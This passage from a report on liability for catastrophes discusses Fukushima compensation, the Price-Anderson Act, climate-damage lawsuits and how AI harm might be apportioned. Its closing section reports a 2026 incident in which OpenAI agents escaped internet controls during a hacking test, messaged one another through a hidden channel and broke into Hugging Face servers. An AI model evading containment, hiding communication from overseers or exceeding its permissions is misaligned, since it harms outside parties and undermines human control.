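Muto asked for more work on breakwaters, permits and equipment. That July he decided to have the Japan Society of Civil Engineers study the forecast before TEPCO acted on it. Management's reason was that experts disagreed, according to Greens Japan's *東電株主代表訴訟・控訴審の株主敗訴* (2025), a protest statement by a small political party. TEPCO had built no defence against a 15.7-metre wave by March 2011.

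On 11 March a magnitude-9 earthquake cut the plant off from the electricity grid. The reactors shut down and the emergency generators started, but less than an hour later a tsunami about 15 metres high flooded the site. It disabled most of the generators and switchboards, many of which were in basements. Without power for cooling, three reactor cores melted, and hydrogen explosions wrecked the buildings around them. More than 150,000 people left their homes. Caixin's *福岛核事故15年后东电公司再遭判赔 废炉作业仍棘手* (2026) reports that over 22,600 still had not returned in May 2026.

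### Unlimited liability for one company

Japan's 1961 nuclear liability law makes the operator of a plant strictly liable, with no upper limit. It also places all the liability on the operator, so victims cannot sue the companies that designed or supplied the reactors. The only exception is for a "grave natural disaster of an exceptional character", and the government took the view that it did not cover this earthquake.

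When only the operator is liable, evacuees know whom to claim from and do not have to show whether a pump, a design or a decision by management caused the release. The industry also needs only one insurance policy per plant, rather than one for every supplier. But suppliers have less reason to worry about dangerous designs. Claimants sued General Electric, Toshiba and Hitachi over the Fukushima reactors anyway, and a Tokyo court rejected their case in 2016.

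Each operator must also hold a fixed amount of cover, which in 2011 was ¥120 billion for a plant of this size. Private insurers excluded earthquakes and tsunamis, so TEPCO had bought that part of its cover from the state. If damage exceeds the required sum, the law lets the government help the operator pay, but it does not specify how much help to give or who should eventually bear the cost.

This rule is tougher on paper than any that Boeing or Uber faced, but TEPCO could not have paid for a disaster this large. Its shares were worth about ¥3.4 trillion just before the accident, roughly one-seventh of the eventual estimate.

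### Who has paid

The government first estimated the cost at ¥11 trillion. In 2016 it raised the estimate to ¥21.5 trillion, as Obayashi and Hamada reported for Reuters in *Japan Nearly Doubles Fukushima Disaster-Related Cost To $188 Billion*. The current estimate of ¥23.4 trillion dates from December 2023 and still appears in Guava News' *Fukushima Nuclear Accident Estimated to Cost ¥23.4 Trillion* (2026).

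| Cost | Estimate | Where the money comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Compensating victims | ¥9.2 trillion | TEPCO, other nuclear operators and electricity customers |
| Dismantling the plant | ¥8.0 trillion | TEPCO |
| Decontaminating land | ¥4.0 trillion | The state, which hopes to recover it by selling TEPCO shares |
| Storing contaminated soil | ¥2.2 trillion | The state, through a tax on electricity |

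TEPCO does not have enough money to compensate the victims, so the state funds the payments through the Nuclear Damage Compensation and Decommissioning Facilitation Corporation, a public body set up after the accident. The corporation cashes bonds it receives from the state and gives the money to TEPCO, which pays the victims. The state borrows to provide the cash, and electricity companies repay the debt from their revenue over decades, as The Asahi Shimbun's *12.1 trillion yen spent so far on Fukushima nuclear disaster* (2022) explains. Taxpayers pay the interest.

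Every Japanese company with a nuclear plant makes a yearly payment to the fund, and TEPCO makes an additional one. These additional payments had reached ¥780 billion by March 2024, less than a tenth of the estimated compensation. Since 2020, electricity customers across most of Japan have also paid a charge for using the grid, which is meant to raise ¥2.4 trillion over 40 years. The government argued that earlier customers should have paid into a reserve for accidents but did not. Households that now buy their power from companies without reactors also pay the charge.

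The plan for the decontamination money is the least convincing. The fund bought ¥1 trillion of TEPCO shares in 2012 and still controls more than half the votes. The government hoped to sell the shares at a profit of ¥4 trillion, which would require TEPCO to have a market value of about ¥7.5 trillion. In April 2026 it was worth about ¥1 trillion, according to Japan IR's *Certification of Revision of the Fifth Comprehensive Special Business Plan* (2026). The fund and TEPCO admit in their joint business plan, *第五次総合特別事業計画* (2026), that they see no path to the target. If they never find one, taxpayers will cover much of the shortfall.

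TEPCO is also behind on its own share. It is supposed to provide about ¥500 billion a year for compensation and dismantling, but averaged ¥427 billion between 2017 and 2024. It has already spent or expects to spend ¥5.4 trillion on dismantling the plant, but has removed almost none of the melted fuel. Two trials with a robotic arm recovered less than 4 grams of the roughly 880 tons in the reactors, and full-scale removal will not begin before 2037, according to Nippon.com's *The State of Fukushima's Recovery 15 Years after 3/11* (2026). The ¥8 trillion estimate could easily prove too low.

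TEPCO's old shareholders lost most of their money, as the share price fell from more than ¥2,000 before the accident to ¥648 in April 2026. But the government did not let the company go bankrupt, so the banks and bondholders who had lent to it got their money back. The rescue kept Tokyo supplied with electricity and left victims with a company to claim compensation from. It also showed lenders that they need not worry much about how safely a large power company runs its reactors.

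### The criminal trial

Prosecutors twice declined to charge anyone at TEPCO, citing insufficient evidence, according to DW's *Japan clears executives in Fukushima disaster case*. Japan allows a panel of citizens to overrule such a decision, and one did. In February 2016, court-appointed lawyers charged Muto, fellow vice president Ichiro Takekuro and former chairman Tsunehisa Katsumata with professional negligence causing death and injury. The case concerned 44 deaths, mostly of sick and elderly people who had to evacuate.

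The defendants said they had known of the tsunami studies but had trusted the staff in charge of nuclear safety. Takekuro told the court, "It is difficult to deal with issues that are uncertain and obscure." The Tokyo District Court acquitted all three in 2019. It found that only a shutdown would certainly have prevented the accident, and that the forecast was not reliable enough to oblige them to order one. The High Court agreed. Katsumata died in October 2024, and the Supreme Court upheld the other two acquittals on 5 March 2025. Those acquittals became final six days later, on the fourteenth anniversary of the disaster. The Japan Times (2025) noted that this left nobody criminally responsible for it.

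The criminal lawyer Masahide Maeda does not find this result surprising. In *東電原発事故刑事上告審決定*, Maeda (2025) argues that Japanese courts in negligence cases have long considered whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm together with what he should have done to avoid it. The more drastic the precaution, the stronger the warning has to be. On that approach, the prosecution made its own task harder by arguing that the plant should have been shut down, because a weaker warning might have been enough to require waterproof doors.

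### The shareholders' suit

The civil case did turn on cheaper precautions. In March 2012 a group of TEPCO shareholders sued five former executives on the company's behalf, so any damages would go to TEPCO and not directly to the evacuees. In July 2022 the Tokyo District Court ordered four of them to pay TEPCO ¥13.321 trillion between them:

¥1.615 trillion (dismantling) + ¥7.0834 trillion (compensation) + ¥4.6226 trillion (decontamination)

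The court held that the forecast was good enough to require action and that waterproofing the main buildings would very probably have prevented the accident. It also found that the fifth executive had neglected his duty, but excused him from paying because he took up his post in 2010, too late for the work to have prevented the accident.

No individual could pay even a thousandth of such an award. After Katsumata died, one of his children accepted the inheritance on the condition of owing no more than the inherited assets were worth, and the rest of the immediate family renounced it. The award mattered mostly as a public finding that specific people had failed to do their jobs.

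On 6 June 2025 the Tokyo High Court reversed the lower court's ruling. The judges accepted that a nuclear accident could threaten the country's survival and that operators had a duty to society to use the latest science to prevent one. But strict liability under the nuclear law applies to the company. To make the directors pay, the shareholders had to show that the directors had breached their own duty of care, which depended on whether they could have foreseen a dangerous tsunami clearly enough to be obliged to act. The judges weighed the possible damage against TEPCO's duty to supply electricity, about 23% of which came from its two Fukushima plants. They concluded that the forecast was not "pressing data" that called for immediate safety measures, according to MarketBeat's *Japanese court rejects damage claims against utility executives over Fukushima disaster* (2025). The shareholders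 said they would appeal to the Supreme Court.

Their lawyer, Hiroyuki Kawai, objected that nobody can predict earthquakes and tsunamis even today, so on this reasoning nobody could ever be liable for ignoring the risk (IMPO, *Japanese Court Rejects Damage Claims Against Utility Executives Over Fukushima Disaster*). That goes too far, because the same panel of experts gave its forecast for the Nankai Trough, off south-western Japan, an A for location, size and probability. A director who disregarded that forecast would have a much weaker defence.

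### How likely does a disaster have to be?

There is a better objection to the ruling, which is that a warning can be too weak to convince a court and still strong enough to justify a precaution. Suppose that a sea wall and waterproof doors would cost ¥1 billion a year over their lifetime and would prevent a ¥23.4 trillion disaster. They are worth buying if the yearly chance of the disaster is greater than

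¥1 billion / ¥23.4 trillion ≈ 1 in 23,400

An earlier study for TEPCO had put the chance of a 10-metre tsunami at slightly less than 1 in 100,000 a year, which, if correct, was too low to justify the precautions. But the method was unproven, and many seismologists favoured a forecast that implied a greater danger. Suppose an executive was 90% sure of the low figure but thought there was a 10% chance that the true risk was 1 in 1,000 a year. The combined risk is about 1 in 9,200, more than twice what is needed to justify the precautions. So an executive who thinks a forecast is probably wrong can still have good reason to act on it.

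TEPCO's own interests would also have favored the precautions, but less strongly, because it stood to lose only about a seventh of the total. By the same calculation, the precautions would have been worth their cost to TEPCO only if the risk was at least about 1 in 3,400.

The judges may still have applied the law correctly. A rule that made executives personally liable for every improbable disaster they had heard of would be unworkable, since a nuclear operator receives many warnings, most of them about disasters that never happen. The real earthquake was also far larger than the one in the forecast. But a foreseeability test gives little protection where the damage would be enormous and the evidence is bound to be incomplete. Muto had the authority to order waterproof doors and information suggesting they were needed, so he would hardly have been a scapegoat if the civil award against him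 had stood.

The state escaped liability on a different ground, although it had promoted nuclear power as national policy and was responsible for regulating TEPCO. A parliamentary commission concluded in 2012 that the disaster was man-made and that the regulators had been too close to the industry. High courts held the state responsible in three of the first four evacuees' cases to reach the Supreme Court, according to CNIC's *News Watch*. But in June 2022 the Supreme Court overturned those rulings and decided that the government did not owe evacuees damages. The judges reasoned that if officials had ordered a sea wall, TEPCO would have built it for the wave in the 2008 calculation, and the real tsunami would still have flooded the plant. Less than a month later, the judges in the shareholders' suit decided that waterproofing would probably have worked. The Supreme Court dismissed appeals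 in nine more evacuees' cases in January 2026. The state has provided most of the cash, although the Supreme Court has not held it responsible for the accident.

### The US system, layer by layer

The United States chose to limit liability instead. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, when companies were reluctant to build reactors because a single accident could ruin them. The Act guarantees a pool of money for victims and caps what the industry has to pay. It is an obvious model for state insurance for AI disasters.

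The owner of each nuclear site must buy $500 million of private insurance for damage to the public. If an accident costs more than that, the owners of all large reactors in the country share the excess equally, up to about $158 million for each reactor. They do not pay this in advance. The Congressional Research Service (2025) counts 95 reactors in the scheme, which gives the following total.

| Layer | Who pays | Maximum |
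|---|---|---|
| Insurance for the site | Private insurers | $0.50 billion |
| Payments after an accident | Owners of all 95 reactors, at $158 million each | $15.01 billion |
| Total | | $15.51 billion |

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, gives a slightly higher total of more than $16 billion in its *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The difference may come from a surcharge of up to 5% that the law allows for legal costs. Adding the full surcharge to the second layer brings the pool to about $16.3 billion.

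The owners' liability stops there. Congress has promised to take whatever action is needed to compensate victims fully after that, but has not committed itself to any amount. The pool would not go far after a disaster like Fukushima. Compensation, decontamination and soil storage there account for ¥15.4 trillion of the estimate, or about $97 billion, which is six times the American pool. (The comparison leaves out the cost of dismantling the plant, because Price-Anderson doesn't cover it.)

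In the United States, as in Japan, victims do not have to work out which company to pursue. Suppliers can be liable, but the operator's cover pays on their behalf. In a serious accident, operators also have to give up most of their usual legal defences, so their liability is close to strict.

### Is the cap a hidden subsidy?

Critics call the cap a subsidy that gives nuclear power an unfair advantage over other energy sources, according to EBSCO's account of the Act. They are right in the sense that others carry a risk the owner does not pay for. The subsidy's yearly value is the chance of a disaster that year multiplied by the damage above the cap. If a disaster would cost $100 billion, about $84.5 billion would be uncovered. At odds of 1 in 100,000 per reactor each year, the subsidy is worth $845,000 per reactor annually. At 1 in 10,000, it is worth $8.45 million. Nobody can say with confidence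 whether the subsidy is trivial or substantial, because nobody knows the odds to within a factor of ten.

The cap can make owners less careful only if they could have paid more than it requires. Many companies could not, and Japan's experience suggests that abolishing the limit would not by itself make them pay. A more serious weakness is that the second layer charges careful and careless owners the same amount. A company whose negligence causes a meltdown pays $158 million per reactor into the pool, as its competitors do. It also loses its own reactor, which is worth billions of dollars, and that loss is probably a stronger reason to be careful than anything in the Act.

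Supporters answer that the scheme gets money to victims quickly. The evidence comes from the accident at Three Mile Island in 1979, where insurers gave emergency cash to evacuated families within days and eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. That was well within the first layer, and no accident has required the second. Owners would pay for the second layer in yearly instalments of up to about $25 million per reactor, so collecting all of it would take more than six years. The scheme therefore guarantees quick payment much better after a modest accident than after a catastrophe.

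The other reply is that sharing the bill gives each owner a reason to watch the rest. If every reactor has a 1 in 10,000 chance of a disaster each year, the chance of one at the other 94 is a little under 1%. That costs the owner of a single reactor about

94 / 10,000 × $158 million ≈ $1.5 million a year

An owner with 20 reactors could owe $158 million for each, or nearly $3.2 billion, after one disaster, so it would have good reason to help pay for inspections. American operators have a joint body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other companies into each plant and grades how well it is run.

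The shared bill may not be the reason for it, though. Congress created the second layer in 1975, but the operators founded the institute only in 1979, after Three Mile Island showed them that one company's accident could turn the public against the whole industry. Japanese operators had the same reason to worry about TEPCO. After Fukushima, all of Japan's reactors shut down, some permanently, and the other operators lost far more than $158 million per reactor. They had not prevented the accident, even though Tohoku Electric and Japan Atomic Power had been studying the same tsunami forecast. A shared loss gives companies a reason to check on one another, but they also need access to each other's plants and some way to make a careless operator change.

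## Climate change: damage with many causes and victims everywhere

Unlike the Fukushima evacuees, people who lose a house or a harvest because the climate has warmed have no single company to claim from. Oil and coal producers, power stations, farmers and drivers all added greenhouse gases to the air, almost always legally, and all gained from doing so. Many of those who suffer most live in countries that burned little fuel, and some haven't been born yet. So far the victims and their governments have paid for nearly all the damage. Claimants, legislators and diplomats have tried to make the largest emitters pay for part of it, but had achieved little by late 2026.

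### Why ordinary liability struggles

Climate change is the problem of many hands on a global scale. A claimant normally has to show that the injury would not have happened but for the defendant's actions. But a flood would probably still have happened without one oil company's emissions. The same is true of each other emitter, so a court that applied the test strictly would have to clear all of them, even though together they caused the flood.

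A claimant who gets past that test meets other difficulties. Negligence is hard to prove against a power station whose emissions comply with its permit. A farmer in Peru has to persuade judges in Germany or Texas to hear his case. People born in 2080 can't sue today, and many of the companies may no longer exist by the time they can. Defendants can also point out that the claimant causes emissions too, for example by driving a car. Insurance Journal's *Scientists Tally Oil Majors’ Climate Damage With Eye to Legal Liability* (2025) reported that only a small fraction of climate suits worldwide had succeeded, and that none of those had led to damages.

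### From market shares to emissions shares

In 1980 the Supreme Court of California faced a smaller version of the problem. Judith Sindell had developed a tumour that she blamed on DES, a synthetic hormone her mother had taken during pregnancy to prevent a miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES, mostly using the same formula, and by the time daughters like Sindell fell ill, many could not find out which company had made their mothers' pills. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, the court let her sue manufacturers that together had supplied a substantial share of the market. Each would pay a share of her damages equal to its share of sales, unless it proved it had not made the pills her mother took.

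If 1,000 daughters each suffered $1 million of harm and one company sold 20% of the pills, that company probably injured about 200 of them and did about $200 million of harm. Under the market-share rule, it pays $200,000 to each of the 1,000, which also comes to $200 million. Most of that money goes to people the company never injured, but the total is about right, so the company has the same reason to test its drug as if every pill could be traced to its maker.

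Emissions shares resemble the market shares used in the DES cases, but they measure something different. Each DES pill came from a single company, and a company's market share served as an estimate of the chance that it had made the pills that harmed a particular person. Carbon dioxide mixes throughout the atmosphere, so every large emitter adds to the warming behind a heatwave, and its share of emissions measures how much it added.

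The physicist Myles Allen proposed a scientific basis for such claims in 2003. Callahan and Mankin (2025), in *Carbon majors and the scientific case for climate liability*, summarise the reasoning. If warming has tripled the risk of a flood, two-thirds of the risk comes from warming, and emitters should together pay for two-thirds of the damage. Let P₀ be the yearly chance of the flood without warming, P₁ the chance with it, D the damage and s one company's share of emissions. The company then owes

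s × (1 − P₀ / P₁) × D

For a flood that does $300 million of damage and a company with 0.5% of emissions, the sum is 0.005 × 2/3 × $300 million, or $1 million.

The usual all-or-nothing rule gives odd results in climate cases. Many courts ask whether a cause was more likely than not responsible for the harm. If warming raised the risk of a flood by half, only a third of the total risk comes from warming, and the victims get nothing. If warming tripled the risk, two-thirds comes from warming, and they might recover all their losses. A proportional rule would pay them a third of their losses in the first case and two-thirds in the second. Courts may refuse to use such a rule, and Callahan and Mankin note that some have limited market-share liability.

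### From a company's emissions to money lost

A company's share of global emissions does not show that it harmed anyone in particular, and fossil fuel companies have argued on this basis that claimants have no right to sue. Callahan and Mankin tried to trace harm from extreme heat to individual companies by comparing the world as it was between 1991 and 2020 with a simulated one in which one company had emitted nothing.

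The researchers began with a public database of how much fuel each company had produced. Between 1920 and 2020, Chevron's operations and the burning of its fuels by customers released carbon dioxide containing 14.2 billion tonnes of carbon. The researchers then ran a simple climate model twice, once with all the world's emissions and once without Chevron's. They repeated the comparison about 1,000 times with different settings, because nobody knows exactly how strongly the climate responds to emissions. On average, Chevron accounted for about 0.025°C of the more than 1°C of warming in 2020.

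A global average does not show how hot it became in Delhi. The next step was to estimate, using 80 simulations from larger climate models, how much global warming raises the temperature of each region's five hottest days of the year. ExxonMobil's emissions, for example, made those days about 0.036°C hotter on average.

Finally, the researchers estimated the economic losses from the heat, using past data on how economies grew in hotter years. Tropical regions lose more than one percentage point of growth for each extra degree on the five hottest days, while temperate regions lose much less. The calculation allows for economies to recover after two or three years.

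| Company | Average estimate of heat losses, 1991–2020 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Aramco | $2.05 trillion | $0.85–3.64 trillion |
| Gazprom | $2.00 trillion | $0.83–3.55 trillion |
| Chevron | $1.98 trillion | $0.79–3.57 trillion |
| ExxonMobil | $1.91 trillion | $0.77–3.43 trillion |
| BP | $1.45 trillion | $0.59–2.60 trillion |
| All 111 companies studied | $28 trillion | $12–49 trillion |

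Callahan and Mankin's conclusion that the scientific case for climate liability is "closed" is too strong, because their results are much firmer for the whole world than for a single place. Even the bottom of Chevron's worldwide range is an enormous sum, but for the Russian heatwave of 2010, Chevron's range runs from a gain of about $1 billion to a loss of $7.7 billion. Courts hear claims from particular places, and the last step of their analysis applies to each place a relationship averaged over many regions and years. As Callahan and Mankin point out, civil courts ask for less certainty than scientists usually want. That may help a claimant prove that a company did some harm, but the court would still have to choose a figure.

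Their accounting also includes two debatable choices. First, they count the fuel that customers burned as the producer's emissions. An electricity company that burned Chevron's gas is just as much a cause, so victims who recovered a full share from both would collect twice for the same emissions. Second, they assume that if Chevron had never sold its oil, nobody else would have sold more, although rivals would have replaced some of it. Thompson's reply to "someone else would have done it" holds for blame, but it does not show that the world would be $2 trillion richer if Chevron had never existed. But the study also leaves out storms, floods and rising seas, so the full damage could be much larger.

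### Lliuya v. RWE

Saúl Luciano Lliuya, a farmer and mountain guide, owns a house in the Peruvian city of Huaraz, below a glacial lake. A flood from the lake killed well over a thousand people in 1941. In 2015 he sued the German energy company RWE, which Noerr's *Lliuya v RWE* (2025) calls Europe's largest single emitter of carbon dioxide. He asked the court to rule that RWE must pay a share of the cost of protecting his property, equal to its share of the world's emissions. He did not ask for damages, because the flood he feared had not happened.

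He put that share at 0.47%. Flood protection at the lake would cost roughly $4 million, so RWE's part was

0.47% × $4 million = $18,800

or about €17,000 at the time. Newer data later cut the share to 0.38%, according to CMS's *Hamm Higher Regional Court dismisses Lliuya v RWE climate action*, which would lower the sum to $15,200.

A court in Essen, where RWE has its headquarters, dismissed the claim in 2016. The Higher Regional Court in Hamm took it more seriously. It visited Peru to gather evidence in May 2022 and heard experts over two days in March 2025, according to EAPIL's *The Regional Court of Hamm Rules on Saul Luciano Lliuya v. RWE* (2025). On 28 May 2025 the court dismissed his appeal. Its experts put the chance of a flood reaching his property at about 1% over the next 30 years, which the judges considered too low to count as a serious threat. According to RWE's own statement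 (2025), they therefore saw no reason to investigate whether the company had contributed to the risk.

The judges did accept his legal argument. German law lets an owner act against whoever interferes with his property, and the court held that a large emitter could in principle have to help pay to prevent climate damage, even on another continent. Columbia Law School's *What Lliuya v. RWE Means for Climate Change Loss and Damage Claims* calls this the most significant part of the ruling. Germanwatch's *Groundbreaking climate ruling against RWE* (2025), from an environmental group that supported Lliuya, says the court made legal history, while RWE says that campaigners failed to create a precedent. Both are partly right. The court's view of the principle did not decide the case and does not bind other German courts, but later claimants can cite it, and one whose property was in greater danger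 could get as far as the question of causation.

The case also shows how a court can undervalue a shared precaution when the claim concerns only one property. Flood protection at the lake would benefit much of Huaraz. If a flood had a 1% chance of happening over 30 years and would do $1 billion of damage across the city, the expected loss would be $10 million, well over the $4 million cost of preventing it. A court that considers only one house might still find the danger to that house too small to support the claim.

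Lliuya asked for a tiny sum, but the principle behind his claim could be very expensive. Callahan and Mankin estimate that each percentage point of the world's emissions since 1850 caused about $834 billion of heat losses between 1991 and 2020. At that rate, RWE's 0.38% share would account for roughly $317 billion, far more than it could pay. This comparison is rough because Lliuya's lawyers measured RWE's share over a different period. Companies facing liability on this scale would be judgment-proof, as TEPCO was.

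### Charging the industry by statute

A legislature can avoid much of the argument about causation by setting a total bill and dividing it among polluters. Vermont passed the first such law in May 2024, and New York followed that December. New York's law imposed strict liability on fossil fuel companies responsible for more than a billion tonnes of emissions between 2000 and 2024. In proportion to their emissions, the companies would have paid a combined $75 billion over 25 years for public works such as better drains and a stronger electricity grid. A company responsible for 4% of their combined emissions would have owed $3 billion, and the state would not have had to prove that the company had caused any particular flood.

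Two federal judges have blocked New York's law. Brenda Sannes ruled against it on 31 August 2026, in a case brought by 22 states and several industry groups, and Kevin Castel on 23 September, in a case brought by the federal government. Both held that federal law governs emissions that cross state borders, and that the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution, does not let a state make companies pay for them. New York argued that it was charging for past emissions, not limiting future ones, but Sannes found that this made no difference, according to Dechert's *New York Climate Superfund Law Struck Down As Federally Preempted* (2026). The state appealed both rulings on 23 October, according to Legal 500's *New York Defendants To Appeal Decisions* (2026). Vermont's law remains in effect while courts consider a challenge, according to Mondaq's *Second Decision To Block New York Climate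 Change Superfund Act Issued*.

Castel called the charge a de facto regulation of emissions. A company could not reduce the charge by emitting less in the future, which makes the description odd, but a company that expected more such laws would have a reason to sell less fuel. Supporters of liability usually count that deterrent as an advantage, and the stronger the deterrence argument is, the harder it is to deny that these charges regulate emissions.

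### Boulder's case in the Supreme Court

The US Supreme Court may decide how much freedom states have to hear lawsuits over climate damage. The city and county of Boulder, Colorado, sued ExxonMobil and Suncor Energy in 2018 over the cost of wildfires, drought and extreme heat, alleging that the companies had misled the public about the dangers of their fuel. Colorado's highest court let the case go ahead in May 2025. According to Fortune (2026), the companies argued that emissions were a national issue, and the Trump administration supported them.

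The justices heard the case on 5 October 2026. Samuel Alito did not take part, and a 4–4 tie would leave the Colorado decision in place, according to CBS News' *Supreme Court wrestles with energy companies' bid to block major climate-change lawsuit*. The Court could also decide that it has no jurisdiction yet, because no trial has taken place. Woodruff (2026), in *Will Boulder’s climate lawsuit proceed?*, thought the conservative majority was broadly sympathetic to the companies, while *Supreme Court Justices Skeptical of Big Oil Bid* (2026), from Common Dreams, an outlet that favours such suits, reported that the justices were sceptical of the companies' case. The decision was likely to take several months.

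Boulder's lawyers stress deception because states have long been able to punish sellers who mislead customers. The same approach has helped Multnomah County in Oregon, which is seeking $51 billion from fossil fuel companies and others after a 2021 heatwave that killed 69 people there. In 2026 a state judge rejected 20 of the defendants' 21 arguments for dismissal, according to Capital Chronicle's *Oregon judge allows Multnomah County climate lawsuit against fossil fuel giants*. She reasoned that the county wanted damages for the companies' alleged deception, not for the pollution itself.

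A claim based on deception makes it easier to show fault, but it adds a step to the proof of causation. Boulder would have to show that people burned more fuel because the companies misled them, and that this extra fuel contributed to its losses. A company's share of total emissions does not measure how much any deception added to them.

### Claims between states

Governments also licensed and subsidised fossil fuels. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, gave its opinion that states have a duty to prevent significant harm to the climate, and that a state that breaches it may have to compensate those it injures. The injured state would have to show a sufficiently direct and certain causal link between the breach and the harm. The judges accepted that this is harder for climate change than for local pollution, but did not think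 it impossible.

The opinion is advisory, and the court can decide an actual dispute only between states that accept its jurisdiction. China and the United States, the two largest emitters, have not accepted its jurisdiction over disputes in general. When governments adopted the Paris climate agreement in 2015, they also agreed that its article on loss and damage provided no basis for liability or compensation.

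Poor countries have instead obtained a voluntary fund, the Fund for Responding to Loss and Damage, which governments agreed to create in 2022. Wealthy nations have since pledged $822 million. The fund had received 176 requests worth $2.8 billion but had paid out nothing by November 2026, according to AFP's *After Nepal floods, loss and damage fund seeks way forward* (2026). Its board planned to award the first $92 million that December. allAfrica's *Who Qualifies for Loss and Damage Funding?* reports that estimates of the losses run into trillions of dollars a year.

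An avalanche of ice and rock in Nepal in August 2026 caused floods that killed more than 1,400 people and left over 5,000 missing. In October the UN climate disaster fund set aside $20 million for Nepal, the most a country can request in one application. AFP's *UN climate disaster fund moves to provide $20 million for Nepal* (2026) compares this with the government's estimate that reconstruction will cost $4.78 billion. The $20 million would cover about 0.4% of that, and Nepal still had to submit a proposal before it could receive the money.

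Contributions to the fund do not follow emissions. The United Arab Emirates and Germany have given the most, at about $100 million each, according to Hindustan Times' *In a first, UN's Loss and Damage Fund sets aside $21.6 million*. Under proportional liability, if warming accounted for half of the risk of Nepal's flood, a state with 10% of past emissions would owe

10% × 1/2 × $4.78 billion = $239 million

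for that one disaster, more than twice what any country has given the fund for all of them. Rich governments have an obvious reason to prefer the voluntary system. At the October meeting, the European Union's representative insisted that even the money for Nepal did not set a precedent.

### Consumers, early ignorance and the role of courts

Perhaps oil companies' customers should pay for the damage, since they chose to buy the fuel and benefited from it. Callahan and Mankin reply that the companies have already profited handsomely from those benefits, and that a medicine's usefulness does not excuse a manufacturer who fails to warn of its side effects. The reply is strongest for emissions from the years when companies publicly cast doubt on the danger. It is weaker for recent decades, when most buyers had heard of climate change and kept buying petrol, often because they had no practical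 alternative.

How much the point matters also depends on who is suing. Boulder's residents have burned a great deal of fuel themselves, while a Peruvian farmer has burned very little. A court could divide fault in percentages, as the jury did between Tesla and its driver, and reduce Boulder's damages accordingly.

A further weakness of a charge on past emissions is that it falls on today's shareholders or customers, because it cannot be added to the price of petrol that people bought in 2005. Some of those shareholders were children when the company sold the fuel. But if the companies pay nothing, the bill goes to taxpayers, many of whom were also children then. Blair Horner, who campaigned for New York's law, says in WXXI News' *Federal judge strikes down NY climate change law* (2026) that without it New Yorkers would lose about $75 billion through higher taxes or reduced services. Neither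 the shareholders nor the taxpayers chose the risk, but the shareholders at least own a company that profited from it.

The companies have a better case that they should not pay for emissions from before anyone understood the harm. Callahan and Mankin calculated that an emitter responsible for 5% of the world's emissions caused $4.2 trillion of heat losses, counting from 1850. The figure falls to $3.3 trillion counting from 1977, when ExxonMobil made its first reported successful projection of global warming, and to $2.5 trillion counting from 1990, around the time scientists reached a consensus. Ignorance could therefore justify reducing the bill by up to about 40%. New York's law counted nothing before 2000, so this objection hardly applied to it.

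The last dispute is over who should decide. Aspen Public Radio's *Supreme Court hears Boulder climate case* (2026) reports that Kannon Shanmugam, the lawyer for ExxonMobil and Suncor, told the Court that if Boulder could sue, about 90,000 municipalities could make energy policy by asking juries for catastrophic damages. Boulder's lawyer, Kevin Russell, replied that the suit only asks the companies to pay for some of the damage and does not aim to reduce emissions. Justice Elena Kagan compared the suit to the states' successful suits against tobacco and opioid companies. Shanmugam answered that smokers were injured more directly.

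He is right that juries are badly placed to set energy policy, and separate trials might assign the same company quite different shares of the blame. A statute with a fixed total avoids that problem. New York's elected legislature passed such a statute, but the judges blocked it using a precedent from a lawsuit. Liz Krueger, one of its sponsors, objected that a legislature raising revenue is different from a city suing for damages. If neither state courts nor state legislatures may act, only the federal government can, and it has taken the companies' side. The judges may have read the Clean Air Act correctly, but their reading leaves the victims to pay unless Congress changes the law.

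### Could courts divide AI harm in the same way?

Some harm from AI could resemble the DES cases. For example, chatbots from several companies might give poor advice about a common medicine, and 1,000 more people a year might suffer liver damage. If few of them could prove which chatbot they had asked, a court could divide the damages among the developers. But it would first need evidence that the chatbots had caused the increase, and most of the market would have to belong to identifiable companies that could pay.

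It would also need a fair way to measure each company's share. The makers of DES sold much the same drug, so equal sales meant roughly equal danger. Chatbots differ. If two companies each answer half of the questions, but one gives dangerous advice ten times as often, a plain market-share rule charges each of them 50%. The careless company actually caused 10/11 of the harm, or about 91%. If u is the number of relevant questions a company's chatbot answered and e its rate of dangerous errors, the company's proper share is

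(u × e) / (the sum of u × e for all companies)

A court would then have to divide that share between the developer and any deployer that built a product on its model. Otherwise, victims could collect twice for the same damage, as they could from an oil producer and the power station that burned its oil.

Few of these figures could be reconstructed decades later, so developers would need to record from the start when and where each version was in use, roughly how many questions of each type it answered, how often it erred in tests, which safeguards were on, and which deployers used it. Counts would usually be enough, so developers wouldn't have to keep every private conversation. Hospitals would need to ask patients whether they had followed a chatbot's advice, ideally starting before any increase, to provide a baseline. Models that people download and run on their own computers would leave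 a gap, because developers cannot see how people use them.

More diffuse harm, such as a gradual loss of trust in what people read online, would be much harder to divide. Nobody has a unit for it comparable to a tonne of carbon dioxide, or a reliable estimate of how much trust there would have been without AI. Where the harm can be measured, courts could encourage AI developers to keep the records by adapting the rule in *Sindell*, under which a manufacturer escaped liability if it could prove that it had not made the pills. A court could hold each developer liable in proportion to its unadjusted market share unless the developer's own records showed that its system had been safer.

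## OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face, 2026

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that other developers share. Agents are AI models that carry out long tasks on a computer without a person approving each step. During a test of their hacking skills, these agents got around the controls meant to keep them off the internet, exchanged messages through a hidden channel and broke into the servers to look for help with the test. OpenAI identified itself as the developer within ten days.

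The damage was modest, but Weil points out in *Who should be responsible for OpenAI’s hack of Hugging Face?* that the same escape could have ended in an attack on critical infrastructure. That makes it a near miss, and OpenAI has disclosed an unusual amount about its own decisions in the incident.

### Two months of warnings

The fullest account is OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), which traces the agents' behaviour back to May.

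| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During a training run, an agent leaves a note for other agents |
| 26 May | An agent reaches the internet without permission, and around this time an OpenAI team notices agents going online and leaving messages |
| 4–5 July | Heavy activity by agents knocks out an internal service, and the security team removes some of their access |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, but agents get back online |
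| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack without knowing whose agents they were |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it connects them to the attack |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models were responsible |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes its technical report |

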